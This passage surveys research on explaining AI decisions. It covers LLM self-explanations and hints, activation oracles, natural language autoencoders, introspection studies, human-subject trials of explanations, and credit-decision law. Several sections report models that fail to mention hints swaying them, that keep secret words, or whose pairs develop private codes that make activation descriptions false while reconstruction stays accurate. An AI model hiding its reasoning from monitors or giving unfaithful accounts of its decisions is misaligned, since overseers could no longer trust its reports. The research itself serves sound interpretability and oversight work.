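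Larger models do not reliably explain themselves better. Mayne and colleagues found that gains rose steadily with size among the Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among the proprietary ones. Young found almost no relation between a model's size and how often it mentioned hints. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) instead tests whether a model can edit an input so that its own answer changes. Success rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, though this trend must level off because success cannot exceed 100%.

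It is also unclear whether reasoning before the answer produces more useful explanations than a justification afterwards. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, compared the two on yes-or-no general-knowledge questions. When a weaker model made the predictions, reasoning raised its accuracy by 30.2 percentage points on average, and justifications written afterwards raised it by 31.5. For a stronger predictor, the figures were 14.9 and 15.6. The benefit depended a good deal on how the researchers had altered the questions.

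### Training a model to describe its own computation

When people ask a language model for its reasons, they rely on whatever ability to explain itself it happened to gain from ordinary training. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) train this ability directly, using experiments on the model to determine the correct answers.

In the experiment closest to the studies of hints, researchers gave the model Qwen3-8B each multiple-choice question with and without a final line such as "Hint: B". They recorded whether the hint changed the answer, and to what. They then trained a second copy of the model, the explainer, to state this result when given the question and the hint. They left the original model unchanged.

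Another experiment concerned activations, the numbers that a network's layers compute and pass on as it processes a text. While the model read "Paris is the capital of", the researchers replaced some of the activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer had to state whether the next word would change, for instance from "France" to "Italy". The table shows how often each explainer described the result exactly:

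| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Removing a hint | Replacing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Untrained copy of Qwen3-8B | 8.9% | 5.0% |

The untrained copy predicted a changed answer for only 8.6% of the questions with hints, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half the answers changed. This fits the earlier finding that models seldom report hints without prompting, and suggests that some training can largely correct the fault.

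In a third task, explainers described features of Llama-3.1-8B, which are patterns in its activations that each respond to one kind of input, such as the names of cities. The descriptions were scored from 0 to 100 for agreement with existing ones. The trained copy scored 76.2, the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored at most 74.1, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. But Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the model under study, scored 77.0, so having similar activations seems to help even when the explainer isn't a copy. With only 0.8% of the training features, the copy reached 71% to 89% of its final performance, depending on the measure.

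These explainers learned to report the results of one kind of experiment, in which the hints all had the same simple form. An explainer that predicts the effect of "Hint: B" may not predict the effect of an applicant's surname. Li, Guo and colleagues therefore want people to check such descriptions by experiment when the stakes are high. To test a single entry in a loan file, the bank can delete it and rerun the model, without an explainer. An explainer would be more useful for choosing which of many possible changes to test.

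Training the internal states that accompany an explanation, instead of the explanation itself, can leave the explanation badly wrong. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, trained small models to write a rationale and then a claim that a program could check. An extra term in the loss rewarded internal states from which a simple classifier could read off the correct result. For explanations of computer code, the classifier succeeded 98.6% of the time, so the right information was present in the network as it wrote, but the rationales, though fluent, described unrelated algorithms.

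### Putting activations into words

If activations contain information that a model's own text omits, a second model might be able to describe them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train language models to answer questions about activations. The question contains a placeholder, and at that position the researchers add the activation to the oracle's own:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

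Here v is the activation from the model under study, h is the oracle's activation at the placeholder, and ‖h‖ is the length of h. The formula rescales v to the length of h, so activations of different sizes have a comparable effect. One might then ask the oracle whether the text that produced v expresses a positive opinion.

The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about hidden instructions that a model had received, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and some require the oracle to reproduce the words before or after the activation.

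Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One group of models gave hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside a model. Oracles matched or beat every earlier method on three of four such tasks. None of the secrets appeared in the prompt, so the oracle could not have found them just by reconstructing the text the model had read.

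Oracles need examples with known answers, and nobody knows the full content of an activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid this with a pair of models. The verbalizer turns an activation into a paragraph, and the reconstructor turns the paragraph back into an activation. Both start as copies of the model under study and first learn from ordinary summaries of text. Further training then rewards them for a small difference between the original activation h and the reconstruction ĥ:

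loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers compare this loss with the loss from a reconstructor that always returns the average activation. Their autoencoders removed 60% to 80% of the loss from that reconstructor.

Researchers tested whether a written description of a model's activations had anything to do with the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 was given a couplet to complete whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of its activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit a mouse instead, then had the reconstructor convert both versions into activations. When they added the difference to the model's own activations, it stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The change worked only about half the time, but it is good evidence that the description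 had picked up something that influenced the next line.

Descriptions can also include made-up details. For a text about a historical dynasty, one might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring words and confirm them by other means. For example, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions repeatedly suggested that the user was a native Russian speaker. This led the team to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

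### Whose knowledge a description contains

The describing model is itself a language model, so it may supply facts that did not come from the activations. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) examined questions that earlier studies had used to test such methods, such as what currency is used in a country that a text mentions. A trained verbalizer given only Llama's activations answered 64% correctly, as did an ordinary copy of Llama given only the text. For another model, Ministral, the verbalizer scored 61% and the copy given the text scored 68%.

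A verbalizer could pass this test by recovering "Japan" from the activations and supplying "yen" from its own knowledge. When the researchers gave a verbalizer knowledge that the model under study lacked, it often used that knowledge to answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes the same problem for oracles, which may reconstruct the text from an activation and then answer from that. The experiments with secret words are better evidence because they rule out this possibility.

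Accurate reconstruction doesn't rule out false descriptions, as *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves. Suppose a verbalizer swapped the phrases "late payment" and "short history" in every description, and the reconstructor swapped them back before using them. The reconstruction scores would stay the same, but anyone who read the descriptions would learn the wrong reason.

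Less orderly versions of this problem occur in practice. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that in an artificial setting with known facts, pairs of models consistently developed private codes, in which reconstruction depended on false wording. Denamganaï also cites an autoencoder whose developers had first taught it implausible descriptions. It reconstructed activations almost as well as a standard autoencoder, but its descriptions contained about a tenth as many plausible claims. An implausible claim might, for example, describe a baking recipe as a text about dogs. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* avoids calling such claims false, because nobody knows for certain what the activation represents.

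Denamganaï measured how much a reader learns from descriptions of one activation. He wrote a true summary of a conversation and several fluent false versions, each with one or two details changed, and had a language model pick the true one. Given only the descriptions, it closed 12% of the gap between uninformed guessing and perfect ranking for one model and about 25% for another. Given the conversation itself, it closed 92% to 100%. Other readers successfully used the descriptions to tell which conversation an activation came from. The descriptions evidently convey the subject much better than the details, which a refused applicant needs.

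### The dispute over self-knowledge

Wang's standard for explanations of human choices can also apply to a model's account of its own decisions. Researchers must rule out a rationaliser, which writes plausible reasons for a known outcome. They must also state exactly what an explanation is meant to capture, use a test suited to that claim, and limit their conclusion to what they tested.

By that standard, the work on removing hints supports a narrow claim. The claim concerns a specific effect, an experiment establishes the right answer, and a different model trained on the same material does worse. Mayne and colleagues also compare self-explanations with rationalisations from outside models, which explain an answer they were shown. The self-explanations do better by a few points. A moderation model's written explanation of why a post broke the rules has not passed such a test just because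 moderators find it convincing.

In October 2025, Jack Lindsey reported evidence in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* that language models can introspect on their internal states. He added the activation pattern for a concept to a Claude model while it was running and asked whether it detected an injected thought. The model sometimes reported one, and seldom did so when he had added nothing.

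In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone can't account for, which they call privileged access. It must also come from a representation of those states as states, which they call second-order computation. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number exceeds a threshold could meet the first condition but not the second, because it would detect tampering reliably without representing anything about itself.

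Singh and colleagues first re-examined experiments in which models learn to predict labels that researchers have computed from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input did as well as the models. When the labels were unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models did little better than always choosing the more common label. These experiments therefore don't establish even that models have privileged access to their own activations.

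Lindsey's experiment meets the first condition, but a model could pass it by noticing that something was odd, without detecting that anyone had changed its activations. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone and used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's result on the original task, but they also reported injected thoughts on many of the new trials. Even when given a separate option for manipulation by the prompt, they couldn't tell the two kinds of manipulation apart. The researchers had no access to the Claude model that Lindsey tested. They conclude only that this evidence is not enough to show introspection in language models, not that the models lack it.

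Singh and colleagues accept that other experiments have better controls. Felix Binder and colleagues found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour does so better than another model with the same information. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different considerations. The models then accurately reported those weights, which an outsider could not have guessed from common sense. Singh and colleagues reply that the first result could come from a model simulating its own answer, and Plunkett's team notes that the second could come from a model's stored knowledge about itself.

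It makes little difference to the refused applicant whether an accurate report comes from introspection, simulation or stored knowledge. Privileged access matters more to her, because without it the model's account of its decision is no better than an informed stranger's. The positive results suggest that models have some such access, especially after training, but they do not show that any particular explanation is true, as the example of the car that swerved illustrates.

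### Classifiers that output only a label

Many of these methods assume that the system being explained can write. A network that sorts digits or loan files cannot, and a language model that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" does not. Some of the methods still apply:

| Method | Network that cannot write | Language model that outputs only a label |
|---|---|---|
| Read the reasoning that came before the label | Impossible | Only if developers have it reason first, which may change the label |
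| Ask for reasons afterwards | Only from a separate writer | Possible |
| Measure whether reasons help predict other labels | Possible for any written explanation | Possible |
| Train an explainer on the effects of removing inputs | Possible with a separate language model | Possible with a copy of the model |
| Put activations into words | Requires the weights and a reader trained for that network | Requires the weights, and the reader can start as a copy |

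Measuring simulatability gain requires only the classifier's labels on similar cases, so a bank could use it to compare a language model's paragraph with a SHAP chart. But the success of outside explanations in the study by Mayne and colleagues might not carry over, because there one language model was guessing the reasons of another. An outsider has much less basis for guessing the reasons of a classifier that depends on an odd combination of pixels.

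An explainer trained on removals also needs no access to the classifier's internals. Llama's results with Qwen's hints suggest that a separate model can learn a good deal about another model's behaviour, though less than a copy of that model can.

Reading a different network's activations is harder. When Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, it correctly answered at most 20% of the questions in any set, while Llama's own verbalizer answered between 41% and 84%. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) tries to overcome this with one shared reader for several models. Those models are also language models, and an image classifier's activations may not correspond to anything people have words for.

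One of Denamganaï's experiments comes closest to a language model that outputs only a label. Two models answered multiple-choice questions without any written reasoning, and some of the questions contained a hint. A linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations, could detect whether the hint had caused the answer. The autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint, and activation oracles did little better. Denamganaï had to run each question again without the hint to establish whether it had caused the answer.

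## Whether explanations help the people who use or face the decision

Loan officers may use an explanation to decide whether to trust a classifier's score. Applicants may use one to find out what to change, or to show that the bank made a mistake. An explanation can be faithful to the classifier and still help with none of these, so researchers have to test it with people.

### An apartment with three bathrooms

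Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people notice a model's mistakes more easily when they can read the model. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with a linear model's help. The model predicted a number instead of a class, but the set-up resembles what Rudin recommends, because some participants could see the whole calculation:

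price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Other participants saw only the predicted price. Two more groups had a model with eight inputs, and again one group saw the weights and the other did not. The models gave nearly the same predictions, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the models.

The formula priced a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms at $1,516,000, over $1 million of it for the bathrooms. In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who could see the formula's workings corrected this price less than people who couldn't, although one would expect them to correct it more. The reported statistics imply a small gap of about 0.19 standard deviations. In the second experiment, with 750 participants and prices closer to the US average, the gap was about 0.34 standard deviations.

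For ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-input formula predicted the model's output better than people who had the eight-input black box. But they followed the model's predictions no more closely, even though following them exactly would have made their own estimates more accurate.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the gap disappeared. In the fourth, some participants received a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, the gap was again about 0.35 standard deviations. With it, people made larger corrections, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. A bank could add such a warning to a black box, since it only requires checking whether an applicant's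 file is unusual.

The participants were laypeople working in one domain, so the results may not hold for experts. The formula did help the researchers, who designed the strange apartments by looking at the weights and noticing how much the model would overvalue an extra bathroom. A readable model may therefore help a developer looking for faults more than it helps someone pricing apartments.

### Explanations that make people agree

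Many earlier studies had found that explanations improve people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their accuracy.

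To remove this advantage, the researchers chose tasks and examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. About 100 people took part in each version of each task. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this was usually a set of words highlighted by LIME. For the logic questions, it was a short argument written by a person.

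When judging beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw LIME's highlights reached 88%. On the other tasks too, people with the AI's help did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations brought no significant further gain. Highlights chosen by a person did no better than LIME's, so LIME's faults are unlikely to be the main reason explanations didn't add to the gain.

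The small overall change hides two opposite effects. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because the AI's mistakes there were obvious to most people. If the AI is right in a share p of cases, explanations raise accuracy by a on those cases, and they lower it by b on the rest, then

change in accuracy = p·a − (1 − p)·b

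If the AI is right in 84% of cases (p = 0.84), a gain of one percentage point in people's accuracy on those cases cancels a loss of about five points on the cases it gets wrong. With p = 0.98, the same gain cancels a loss of 49 points. An explanation that only makes people more likely to agree with a very accurate AI can therefore look helpful in a study, while making them much worse at catching its rare mistakes.

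Bansal and colleagues also tested an explanation that gave reasons for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with its low-confidence answers less often, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. They still liked the explanation, and on beer reviews, 70% of those who saw a version prepared by a person found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

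### Clinicians and a biased model

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a similar test that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues ran with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. The researchers randomly assigned them to see an AI model's ratings alone or with a heat map of the chest X-ray.

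For half of the cases with AI ratings, the researchers used models that they had deliberately trained to be biased. One gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Ratings alone | Ratings and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
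| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, the heat maps improved accuracy by 2.3 points (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The true benefit could therefore be moderate, but even a 7.2-point improvement would not undo all of the harm.

Some of the heat maps did show the fault by highlighting areas of low bone density, which is common in patients over 80 but irrelevant to the diagnosis. In the husky experiment, by contrast, most students recognised that the classifier relied on snow. Ribeiro and colleagues had asked those students how the classifier worked, while Jabbour's clinicians were trying to diagnose a patient. Snow is also easier to recognise as irrelevant than bone density, which a clinician would have to connect with age.

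### When explanations have helped

The meta-analysis *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026) found that, on average, people did better with an AI's prediction and an explanation than with no support, but that explanations added little to the prediction alone. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains.

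Experts also seem to benefit little from heat maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. Of the decisions they changed after seeing the explanation, 31% were changed for the worse or were otherwise incorrect.

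Written explanations have had disappointing results as well. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recorded people's answers after they saw a prediction and again after they saw an explanation. When the prediction was wrong, 33.67% of their answers were right both times. When the prediction was right, their accuracy fell from 64.81% to 62.04%. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only predictions were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with explanations written to vary in persuasiveness.

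Explanations can help more when they contain useful information that people don't already have. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes a way to measure this and applies it to two earlier studies. In a task about detecting deceptive text, all three kinds of explanation improved people's decisions. In the review task used by Bansal and colleagues, the explanations gave people almost no new information about the right answer. This is probably because people can usually tell from a beer review whether its author liked the beer, but few know the signs of a fake review.

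The clearest recent success comes from *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which people judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. The researchers trained a program to imitate the decisions of people who had read explanations, then used it to train a language model to write explanations that lead people to the right answer. People who read these explanations were right 63.8% of the time, compared with 50.2% for people who saw only the text. With five other kinds of explanation, accuracy ranged from 51.2% to 55.2%.

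One of those five came from the same method, but using language models' decisions instead of people's. Language models had been right 76.4% of the time after reading the original explanations, while people had done little better than guessing. Mayne and colleagues also used language models as readers when they measured whether explanations help predict a model's answers, so the gains they found may not carry over to people.

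Explanations may also help people decide when to leave a task to the AI. In the two experiments of *Knowing (Not) to Know*, experts could make a prediction themselves or delegate it to the AI. Those who had first received an explanation of the AI's overall logic, not of any single prediction, judged their own ability more accurately and so delegated more often and more effectively.

These successes are too few and too different to support a general rule, and most studies give people little chance to learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) examined 74 studies. The typical study was a single session of about 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback on whether the answers were right, and only ten studies included any feedback. A loan officer who works with the same classifier for years might learn which of its explanations to distrust, although she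 would never find out whether the applicants she refused would have repaid.

Organisations can also combine people and AI without explanations. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) tests a method in which a person and an AI judge a case separately and, if they disagree, a second person decides. It compares this method with giving people the AI's advice and an explanation, using earlier data from 1,423 people. The method was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons. For dermatologists, explanations did not improve on advice alone, while the new method raised accuracy by three percentage points. The method did worse in some comparisons on fake hotel reviews, where people do barely better than guessing and so add little to the AI's judgment.

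### What the law requires

Unlike the loan officer, the refused applicant does not have to decide whether to trust the score. Where she lives partly determines what she can learn about it.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Where it allows them, people generally have the right to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. They can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

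In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court explained what "meaningful information" means. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that this person could require an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complicated formula is not enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

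Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation, even for decisions that aren't fully automated. It covers decisions based on the output of most kinds of high-risk AI system, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, if the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask whoever used the system for a clear explanation of the decision's main elements and the system's role in it. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

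Article 86 of the Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that define high-risk systems, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 refers to those systems, so even if its own date stays the same, it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on it before the postponed rules apply.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, saying that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. But the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor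 counted against her. "Length of credit history" can be a sufficient reason, even though it doesn't tell her how much longer her history would need to be.

The commentary accepts two ways to choose the reasons in a points-based system. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just qualified, or furthest below all applicants. Suppose she got 10 points for her payment record and 15 for the length of her credit history:

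| | Payment record | Length of history |
|---|---|---|
| Her points | 10 | 15 |
| Average of those who just qualified | 18 | 26 |
| Average of all applicants | 25 | 24 |

As with Shapley values, the main reason depends on the comparison group. Compared with those who barely qualified, the applicant is 8 points behind on payment record and 11 on history, so history comes first. Compared with all applicants, she is 15 points behind on payment record and 9 on history, so payment record comes first.

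### Recourse and contestation

A reason can help the applicant learn what to change so that the bank accepts her next time (recourse), or show that the bank should not have refused her (contestation).

Under the first loan formula, a longer credit history would get the applicant the loan, and knowing this is useful for recourse. But if the late payment belongs to someone else with the same name, she shouldn't have to wait until her history is longer. She needs to know that the payment is on her file and that the bank would have accepted her without it.

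Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that the facts most useful for contesting a decision are often useless for recourse. A rejected job applicant can't change her race or age, but she has strong grounds for complaint if a change in either would have got her an interview. Recourse also assumes that the decision is valid and that the decision-maker, such as a bank, is helpful, while contestation sets the applicant against a decision-maker that may prefer not to reveal its mistakes.

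Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish two ways in which a decision can be wrong by the bank's own standards. Suppose the bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and accepts anyone whose probability of repaying is above a threshold τ. A refusal is normatively incorrect if the applicant would in fact have repaid. It is epistemically incorrect if her true probability of repaying, given the facts that the bank considers, is above τ. In symbols, the bank should accept her if

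p(x) > τ

where x is her true data and p(x) is the true probability. What it actually checks is whether

p̂(x̃) > τ

where p̂ is the classifier's estimate and x̃ is the data on file. A bad estimate or bad data can therefore lead to the wrong decision. If τ is 80%, refusing someone with a true probability of 70% is epistemically correct, even if she would have repaid.

### An error nearby

People often judge an explanation by rules of thumb. They expect very similar loan applicants to get the same decision, a higher income not to hurt an application, and certain facts to be enough for approval. If an explanation breaks one of these rules and the rule is correct, the classifier has made an error. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, this error lies near the applicant's case, but they also show that the decision about her may still be correct.

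In a standard dataset of 1,000 German borrowers, a decision tree refused an applicant who had asked for a loan of 1,344, but would have accepted the same person for 1,382. LIME also showed that asking for more money raised the chance of acceptance. This is good evidence of a bad classifier. The tree was right only 68% of the time on test cases, while calling everyone a good risk would be right about 70% of the time. But the inconsistency doesn't show whether this applicant would have repaid, so the mistake could have been accepting the larger loan rather than refusing the smaller one.

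Freiesleben and colleagues base their counterexamples on a simpler case, in which each applicant has a single number x between 0 and 1 that is also the true probability of repaying. The bank should accept anyone above 0.5. Its classifier estimates the probability as 2x for x up to 0.5 and as 2 − 2x above that, so it accepts people between roughly 0.25 and 0.75.

- **Counterfactual.** An applicant at 0.20 is refused, but would have been accepted at 0.26. The two cases are so similar that they should get the same decision, and the different results reveal an error. But the error is accepting the person at 0.26, whose true probability is well below 0.5. The refusal at 0.20 was right.
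- **LIME.** For an applicant at 0.60, LIME correctly reports that a higher x would lower the estimate, although it should raise it. The estimates nearby are wrong, but the bank accepts this applicant and everyone close to her, and all of them should be accepted.
- **Anchor.** For an applicant at 0.55, the anchor is "x between 0.25 and 0.75", which always leads to acceptance. This conflicts with the correct rule that anyone below 0.5 should be refused. The classifier is wrong about people between 0.25 and 0.5, but right about her.

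The last example works only because the applicant at 0.55 falls outside the rule that the anchor breaks. If an applicant meets a condition that the bank agrees is enough for a loan, refusing her is an error in her own case. But the agreed condition and the refusal already prove the error, so she doesn't need the anchor.

### Three kinds of evidence for an appeal

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that bear on the applicant's own case.

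The first is disagreement between equally good models. The bank could train 100 classifiers by the same procedure, varying choices such as the random seed. Suppose 60 refuse her and 40 accept her. If she should get the loan, 60 of them are wrong, and if she shouldn't, 40 are wrong. At least 40 are wrong either way. If the bank has no reason to prefer the one it uses, the probability that a classifier chosen this way gets her case wrong is at least 40%. In general, the probability of an error is at least

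min(share that accept, share that refuse)

This minimum can't exceed 50%, so it can't show that a refusal is more likely to be wrong than right, but it is a good reason for someone to look at the case again. If all 100 classifiers agree, the minimum is zero, but they may all be wrong, for instance because they learned from the same bad labels. The bank has to draw the classifiers at random, without looking at her file, or it could pick a set that agrees with its decision.

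The second kind of evidence is that the data is incorrect. If the applicant can prove that the late payment isn't hers, and the classifier would accept her without it, the bank should reverse its decision. This argument depends on the classifier being right when it has the correct data. A bank can hardly object, since it relies on the classifier for everyone else. To show this, the applicant needs to see the data on her file and try out corrected entries. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend giving people a limited number of such queries, which they call what-if access.

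The third is a fact the classifier never considered that would change the decision. A student accused of cheating might produce earlier drafts and an edit history that show how she wrote her essay. Even if the detector made the best possible use of the essay alone, the school should take the drafts into account.

To support this, Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal decision-maker makes no more mistakes on average after receiving extra information. Their proof counts all mistakes equally, which fits a threshold of 50%. A bank with a threshold of 80% treats a bad loan as worse than a wrongful refusal, and extra information could make it refuse more people who would have repaid. If the bank's mistakes are weighted as its threshold implies, their total still can't rise on average.

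This evidence is also the hardest to use. The bank's classifier has no input for the new fact, so nobody can rerun it with that fact included. The applicant has to argue that the fact makes her likely enough to repay, and the result may depend on how well she negotiates.

Freiesleben and colleagues think people in the EU arguably already have rights to all three. The right to give one's point of view would cover presenting new facts, and the duty to correct inaccurate data supports letting people see their files. They read the right to an explanation as including what-if queries and information about disagreement between models. Including disagreement between models is the most ambitious part, since the Dun & Bradstreet judgment does not require a company to train extra classifiers. They acknowledge that this could be expensive and might expose trade secrets, but reply that a bank that can't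 support appeals perhaps shouldn't automate the decision.

### Counterfactuals as grounds for appeal

Wachter and colleagues recommended counterfactuals partly because they could help people contest decisions. Huang and Grote defend a limited version of this claim. They argue that a counterfactual only has to provide enough evidence to start a review, not enough to overturn the decision. The results about nearby errors are less damaging by this standard. For example, if a bank rejects an applicant but would have accepted her for a slightly larger loan, it has a good reason to check the decision, even though this doesn't prove that she deserves a loan.

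Counterfactual explanations are most useful for challenging discrimination. If a company would have interviewed an applicant had she been white, with everything else the same, she can object without showing that she was the best candidate. Freiesleben and colleagues' argument doesn't apply here, because they deliberately leave aside ethical objections and consider only whether the decision was accurate.

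A counterfactual about race helps a rejected job applicant only if she receives it. Many different changes could have led to an interview, and the company may prefer to tell her that she needed another year of experience. Checking each forbidden feature separately can also miss discrimination. A classifier might reject a black woman, a white woman and a black man but accept a white man, all with the same record. With k yes-or-no features, there are 2ᵏ − 1 combinations of changes to check, which is 7 for three features and 1,023 for ten.

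Counterfactuals can also help people find overruling facts. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital's model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for Yaojun, who is vegan. If he ate meat, the model would not have predicted this. The pattern is reasonable, since vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause too much iron, so the usual reason doesn't apply to him. He could tell from the counterfactual that he should mention his thalassemia, though he needed some medical knowledge to see the connection.

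Counterfactual explanations are a poor way to find errors in the data. In another example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio. She would notice the mistake if the bank told her that a lower ratio would have been enough and she knew that hers was already lower. But the bank might give her a counterfactual about a different factor. Showing her the file would be simpler and would reveal the error every time.

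Huang and Grote therefore want people to choose their own counterfactuals and test several of them on the classifier. This is almost the same as the what-if access that Freiesleben and colleagues recommend. Queries have to be limited, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the classifier or infer private information about other people. Applicants may not know which queries to make, so Huang and Grote suggest giving them a case worker who knows the law, the model and earlier appeals. The case worker could tell the refused applicant to check the late payment first.
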